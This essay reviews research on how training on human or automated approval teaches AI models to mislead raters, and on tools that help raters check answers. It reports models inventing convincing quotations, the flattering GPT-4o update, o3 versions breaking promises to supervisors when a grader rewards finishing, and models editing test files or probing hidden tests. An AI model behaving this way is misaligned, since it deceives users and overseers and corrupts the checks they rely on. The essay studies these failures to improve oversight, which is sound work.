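In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on flawed approval makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text, then argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 raters through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each rater saw the text, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Raters earned $3 for each correct judgment and $1.50 for each wrong one.

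In the second task, a model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. When they were certain of their verdict, they earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong. The difference was smaller when they were less confident.

The researchers trained the models with three reward signals:

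- **Task-specific:** a reward model that imitated people's earlier judgments of similar arguments.
- **General:** a reward model trained on visitors' votes on Arena.
- **Simple tests:** a reward for passing the two easiest of a problem's test cases.

They chose the last signal because raters in a pilot had tested each program with an average of only 2.4 simple cases. This signal predicted the raters' verdicts (r = 0.59) almost as well as one rater's verdicts predicted another's (r = 0.63), and better than true correctness did (r = 0.49).

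Raters then judged answers to 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training:

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs, simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

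The models' true accuracy barely improved. For the last row, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. Once the model had been trained with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time, though this is partly because the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection.

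As a control, the researchers trained models on true correctness, and raters judged 160 of the questions again. Accuracy rose, and raters' approval of wrong answers increased much less than it had under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, rather than training itself, caused most of the earlier increase.

But in the control, overall approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the model had learned to pick the right option without learning to argue for it well, so raters often chose "unsure". A company that compared these models by approval alone would have preferred the ones trained on the flawed rewards.

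Training changed the models' wrong answers in ways that suited the raters' methods. On the reading questions, the original model sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. One rater approved a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it.

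Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater tried. After training, some passed all of the rater's three to five tests but failed most of the full set. In one example, the model's program passed 58.3% of the full set before training and 26.8% after, but only the later program passed every test the rater wrote.

The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate, named parts and more tangled logic. They contained fewer of the common mistakes that raters looked for first. Raters who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their tests, which were the only kind of check the program was likely to pass.

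### Trying as hard and missing more

Wen and colleagues found no sign that raters made less effort with the answers the model gave after training. On the reading questions, raters used the full three minutes before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Nine of the ten programming raters still made more mistakes after training.

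These results fit a loss of ability (a lower d) better than laziness (a lower v). The evidence is stronger for the programs, because the researchers counted the tests raters ran, and each test is a check. On the reading questions they measured only time, and a rater can spend three minutes on the model's argument without looking at the text. The time limit also hides any extra effort raters would have liked to make. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a quarter of an hour's reading, so nobody had time to check an argument against the whole text.

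Money alone doesn't explain the raters' effort. Before training, they judged 57% to 59% of the reading questions correctly, 7 to 9 points better than guessing. A correct verdict earned $1.50 more than a wrong one, so three minutes of work gained them 11 to 14 cents over guessing on average, or less than $3 an hour. Even a rater who was always right would have gained only 75 cents per question over guessing.

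The programming raters also seem to have had other motives. Their payment scheme paid more on average for claiming to be certain than for claiming to be 75% sure, as long as a rater had better than a one-in-six chance of being right. Yet they said they were 75% sure of most of the extra wrong programs they approved after training. They may not have worked out which claim paid more, or they may have wanted to report their doubts honestly.

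Selection probably helped as well. The researchers first hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who did badly in a trial round. They checked in particular for blind agreement with the model, careless testing of programs and verdicts that appeared to be written by ChatGPT. The experiment therefore shows what can happen to conscientious raters, but it doesn't measure how conscientious the typical rater is.

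### What the models could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) cast doubt on how realistic the training was in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They ran the experiment's code, planning to build on it, and found that their trained models gave the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They traced this to the texts, which the code cut to 482 tokens each, about a tenth of the average length, before the model received them. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened texts as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received only the question, the options and the model's argument, without the text. So the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it.

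Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance. Even then, the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur, so that part of the original result may depend on the older model or how they prompted it.

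According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the information was missing by design, since real raters often can't read everything either. This reply has some merit, because a rater who never opens the court ruling has no more information about it than a reward model that isn't given the text. But Wen and colleagues presented their method as standard RLHF, and developers would normally try to avoid training a model mostly on questions it can't answer.

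In the approval formula, the shortened texts made e very hard to lower and the reward model's v was zero, so there was almost nothing left to reward except persuasion. The control complicates this slightly, because training on true correctness did make the answers more accurate. If that training used the same shortened texts, the model could still learn something about which options tend to be right.

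In their re-run, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human raters, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. A model can make fewer errors while the remaining ones get harder to spot. They also tested only one of the two reward models for reading questions, partly because each run took eight powerful processors about three days.

The programming result has had less scrutiny. Chandna and colleagues found that the study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit could have encouraged dense code, which might partly explain why the programs became harder to read. It explains less well why wrong programs passed the raters' tests, since training rewarded programs for passing very similar tests.

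The human results still show that some training makes errors harder for careful people to catch. It is much less certain how often ordinary RLHF does this, and the re-run suggests that a model given the evidence may learn to answer correctly instead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased both approval and misleading language. The share of answers with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%, a reported increase of 48%. In a test about selling products, all four measured kinds of misleading language increased, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

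### A flattering update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can encourage misleading answers, and they note that user feedback has already had this effect in a real product. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

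The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also acknowledges that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

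OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks used to train the update. If people click thumbs up when a chatbot praises their business plan, a model trained on those clicks will do well in a trial that counts them. To find this kind of fault, a company needs a measure that doesn't have the same weakness as the training reward.

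The case is weaker evidence about checking, since users may simply enjoy praise. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether an increase in sycophancy comes from the reward, the method that trains the model on it, or both. The paper proposes changing the training so that agreement with the user's opinion can't increase, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce.

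### Learning what the grader rewards

So far, training has favoured certain features of answers, such as citations or praise. A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The grader was an automated process.

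When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for a high score behaves like one that aims to do what its developers want. To separate the two, the researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. For a second copy, the documents swapped these preferences. If the two copies then write code differently, the difference shows whose preference has more influence.

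During training, the grader's preferences gained influence relative to the preferences of users and OpenAI's leadership and the requirements of an invented European law. Results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other parties against each other. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to instructions in general.

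The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
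|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other version when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, and much less honest when they didn't. Anyone who saw only the 9% figure would have thought it the safer model. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

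A model that responded to human raters in this way might be accurate on questions they seem likely to check and careless on the rest. Ordinary training on approval already pushes in that direction, as the example of dates and sources suggests. But a model with a general strategy could adapt as soon as it had information about what the raters check, without many more rounds of training. This is an inference, because the experiment had no human raters. It also covered a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

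### When programs and AI models do the grading

Automatic tests and AI graders now do much of the work that human raters used to do, so the limits on raters' effort largely matter less and less. A program that tests every answer has a v of 1, and neither fatigue nor tone affects its results. Even a mediocre test can catch more errors than a good rater who checks only sometimes. With the earlier numbers, a rater who checks half the answers and finds 80% of the errors in them catches 40% of wrong answers, while a test that runs on every answer but finds only 60% of errors catches 60%.

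But d still matters, and training can lower it. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was an automatic test that ran every time but covered only two simple cases. The model learned to pass those without getting much better at the task. The models trained on true correctness had to pass the full set of about 34 tests per problem, and they did improve. Thorough tests can therefore fix much of the problem, if someone can write them.

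Models can also interfere with a test. Højmark and colleagues studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with a reward for passing tests. Both learned to edit the test files. After this training, the grader's preferences had more influence on one model in particular. The average gap between its two copies on a set of short programming tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by the AI testing organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted code designed to reveal information about hidden tests.

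AI graders don't get bored as human raters do, and they can judge questions that no simple program can settle, such as the tenancy case. But a grader that sees only the answers can't check them, and one trained on human ratings may have learned to rely on the same cues as the raters. Giving a grader the sources and the tools to search them should help more than asking it to think harder.

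## Making checks cheaper, and making raters stop to think

Good sources and search tools can make checking easier for human raters, or make a check more likely to find an error. Pay and accountability instead change how much a rater gains from a right verdict. An interface can also make raters less sure of their first impressions, so that a check seems more worthwhile.

Lower costs matter most when models make few errors. With the earlier numbers, a rater who pays $1 per check stops checking once fewer than 12.5% of answers are wrong. If a tool cuts the cost to 20 cents, the rater keeps checking until the error rate falls below 2.5%. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the tool cuts missed errors from 50 to 10 in every 1,000 answers.

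But a cheap check can replace a better one. Suppose the 20-cent check finds only 60% of errors, and 20% of answers are wrong. Without it, the rater would do the full check, which is worth $1.60 and costs $1. The cheap check is worth $1.20 and costs 20 cents, so the rater prefers it. If it finds nothing, the chance of error drops to about 9%, which is too low to justify a full check. The rater now misses 80 errors in every 1,000 answers instead of 40.

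### Quotes with and without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of helping raters judge whether sentences from Google's chatbot were accurate. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. In an example about whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, it quoted one page on how much adults need (40 mg a day) and another on how much strawberries contain (58.8 mg per 100 grams). Software confirmed that each quote appeared word for word in the search results, so raters didn't have to check for invented quotes.

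Separate groups of about 70 paid raters saw different parts of this output. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker's verdicts on these sentences were right only 60.5% of the time.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
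| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is inferred from Jain and colleagues' other figures. Showing raters only quotes helped when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts did best when it was right, but far worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. They followed the verdict as a cue, despite an on-screen warning that it could be incorrect and a bonus for accuracy.

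Quotes can still mislead. In the tenancy case, a genuine quote from the trial judge's earlier ruling would support Answer A, and a rater who saw only that quote would have less reason to look for the appeal ruling.

The benefit also faded as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of that rise may reflect weaker raters dropping out. Showing quotes no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output, including the fact-checker's confidence, made raters less accurate (p = .004). A tool tested on new raters is therefore worth testing again a few months later.

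### Smaller steps and ready-made tests

Splitting an answer into claims can show a rater where to look. In the tenancy case, only the claim about repair costs needs a check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which people were better at checking and steering an AI's data analysis when the AI broke the work into steps and assumptions they could edit.

Smaller steps have drawbacks too. Jain and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which showing a decision in several steps could reduce blind trust in an AI but also make people reject good advice. Claims that are each true can also mislead when combined. For example, an answer might correctly report that the tenant won and that the repairs cost $4,000, and leave the reader to assume that the landlord has to pay.

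When raters check programs, their employer can supply tests that run with one click. Wen and colleagues' raters had to write their own tests, and the model learned during training to pass the few simple cases they tried. Ready-made tests should include unusual inputs, and the model under review shouldn't write all of them, because its program and its tests could share the same misinterpretation of the task.

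### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics has a much more thorough automatic check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer usually checks every step of a formal proof down to the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* that recent AI lets mathematicians formally verify their own papers if they subscribe to a leading model.

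On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), but the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow, including when the cause is a wrong sign that people would easily overlook.

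People still have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

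A statement that is true but too narrow is harder to catch, because it can have a valid proof. If someone stated Fermat's theorem only for n = 3, Lean could accept a proof that doesn't cover any other case.

The Lean code for about 38 of OpenAI's 290 formalised theorems doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never said it did. For example, one paper settles an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Comparing a statement with a paper can also take a lot of reading. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

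The words "checked in Lean" can therefore act as a cue too. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes claims verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". This cue is far more reliable than a citation, but a rater who relies on it hasn't compared the statement with the paper. Most rating tasks, including the tenancy case, also have no formal statement to prove.

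### Critiques and debates

When no program can settle a question, another AI model can suggest what to check. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would have missed. In 2024 OpenAI's CriticGPT did something similar for code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. More thorough critiques tended to include more imaginary problems.

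A good critique makes a check take less effort and more likely to succeed. A rater who reads "The court sent the question of repair costs back to the trial judge (page 18)" can check one page instead of 20, whereas "Answer A overstates the ruling" leaves them to search the whole ruling or take the critic's word for it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, warn that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could defeat the purpose of involving a person.

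In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's false claims. Two recent experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The table shows how often people were right before and after:

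| Claims | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Little-known science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the second experiment, the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, so its 16-point gain probably exaggerates the benefit. The final scores, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for the single adviser, are a fairer comparison. The single adviser did the most harm to people who had started with mainstream scientific views on COVID-19, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. A rater who reads one AI's argument for its own answer is in a similar position.

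Jain and colleagues found no benefit from a simple form of debate, in which raters saw two full outputs from the fact-checker, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The debate didn't lead raters into more errors when the fact-checker was wrong, but they may have ignored it, since it was twice as long as any other form of help.

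Reading a debate involves weighing arguments but doesn't in itself include a check. Carro and colleagues note that in earlier experiments debate helped when the debaters could read a source that the judge couldn't see, but had no consistent benefit otherwise. In the tenancy case, debate would probably help most if the rater couldn't get past the paywall and the debaters could quote the ruling. A rater who has the ruling might do better to read it instead of a debate.

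Debate is less dependable with weaker AI models as judges. In one of Carro and colleagues' settings, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may be due to chance (p = .068). They also cite two 2026 studies that used debate for training. In one, it reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary AI feedback. In the other, math accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

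### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that try to stop people from accepting an AI's answer too quickly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people removed the right ingredient:

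| Design | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people without an AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people in the forcing groups chose correctly slightly less often than those who saw the suggestion immediately (about 67% against 72%), so they seem to have rejected some good advice as well as bad. The three forcing designs didn't differ clearly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

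These designs have other drawbacks. Participants rated them more complex, at an average of 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for immediate suggestions. Average trust and liking were only slightly lower, and those differences could be due to chance, but people tended to perform best when the AI was wrong in the conditions they trusted and liked least. For a rater who spends two minutes on each pair of answers, a 30-second wait would lengthen the task by up to a quarter.

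People who enjoy thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of this group who got the whole replacement right from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups did get better at choosing which ingredient to remove. The people who enjoyed thinking also liked the forcing designs less than immediate suggestions, while the others showed no clear preference.

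Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who scored low on need for cognition. Training people to slow down on their own initiative has also had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which it helped mental health professionals make fewer diagnostic errors, and a study in which it didn't help medical students.

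*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which people received only part of an AI's explanation, to make them think about the rest. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people given no explanation, but more than people given a full one. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. A full explanation probably makes errors easy to see in such tasks, so making the check easier may work better there than making people think harder.

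Deciding first also relies on the rater having a reasonable first answer. A rater who guesses that courts usually make landlords pay, then reads the same claim in Answer A, will probably feel surer of it. An employer could instead ask the rater to find the relevant passage and write down what it says before seeing either answer, but the experiments above didn't test this.

An AI can also lower a rater's confidence by admitting doubt. In the six-person pilot by Sohn and colleagues, participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure", compared with 30% of the others. But the reported averages seem to imply that when a source was irrelevant and participants didn't open it, they accepted the answer nearly every time, which is hard to believe.

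Contradictions may have a similar effect, as they did in Maheswaran and Chaiken's 1991 experiment. The tenancy answers already contradict each other about repair costs, but a hurried rater could miss the contradiction. Highlighting it would show the rater that at least one answer is wrong and point to what needs looking up. Nobody in the studies described here tried this with raters.

### Sending answers to people who can check them

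A company can let an AI judge some answers and have human raters judge the rest, instead of helping every rater with every answer. Jain and colleagues ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. When the share was above 62%, they accepted the AI's verdict. Otherwise, they used the majority verdict of several human raters.

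The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time and the human majority 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, people did better than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%), so using human ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When raters also saw the AI's quotes for those sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

Practice may explain part of the last gain, because some of the raters who saw the quotes had taken part before. In the later round, experienced raters without help brought the combination to 90.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably inflates the results a little.

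This kind of routing can't catch errors in the AI's high-confidence verdicts. The figures imply that the AI misjudged roughly 236 sentences, and that about 125 of these never went to a person because the AI's confidence was high. These unchecked errors make up about three quarters of the errors left after the best combination. A company could find some of them by also sending people a random sample of the high-confidence verdicts.

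To send each answer to a suitable rater, employers need to know what each rater can check. A job title is a poor guide, since the specialists in the *DeepFact* pilot did worse just outside their own area. Employers could test raters on a few questions with known answers in each subject, then send tenancy cases to those who find the errors in the tenancy questions. A housing lawyer costs more per hour but may need far less time.

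Raters can also help with routing by reporting that they could not check an answer. Jain and colleagues let raters choose "Can't confidently assess" or skip a sentence, but asked them to avoid both and counted "Can't confidently assess" as wrong. An employer that counts it as wrong gives raters a reason to guess.

Paying too much for "could not check" causes a different problem, because raters may choose it even when they could check. Suppose a right verdict earns $10, a wrong one nothing and "could not check" $8. A rater who is 60% sure would earn $6 on average by guessing. A check that costs $1.50 and finds 80% of errors would make them right 92% of the time, for an average of $7.70 after the cost, so they skip the check and take the $8. If "could not check" paid $7 instead, they would make the check, and a rater blocked by a paywall would still earn more on average by saying so than by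 guessing.

If the company drops these answers, the model gets no feedback on the questions that are hardest to check. It could instead pass them to another rater and ask the first one what went wrong, to find out whether the next rater needs a law degree or access to the ruling.
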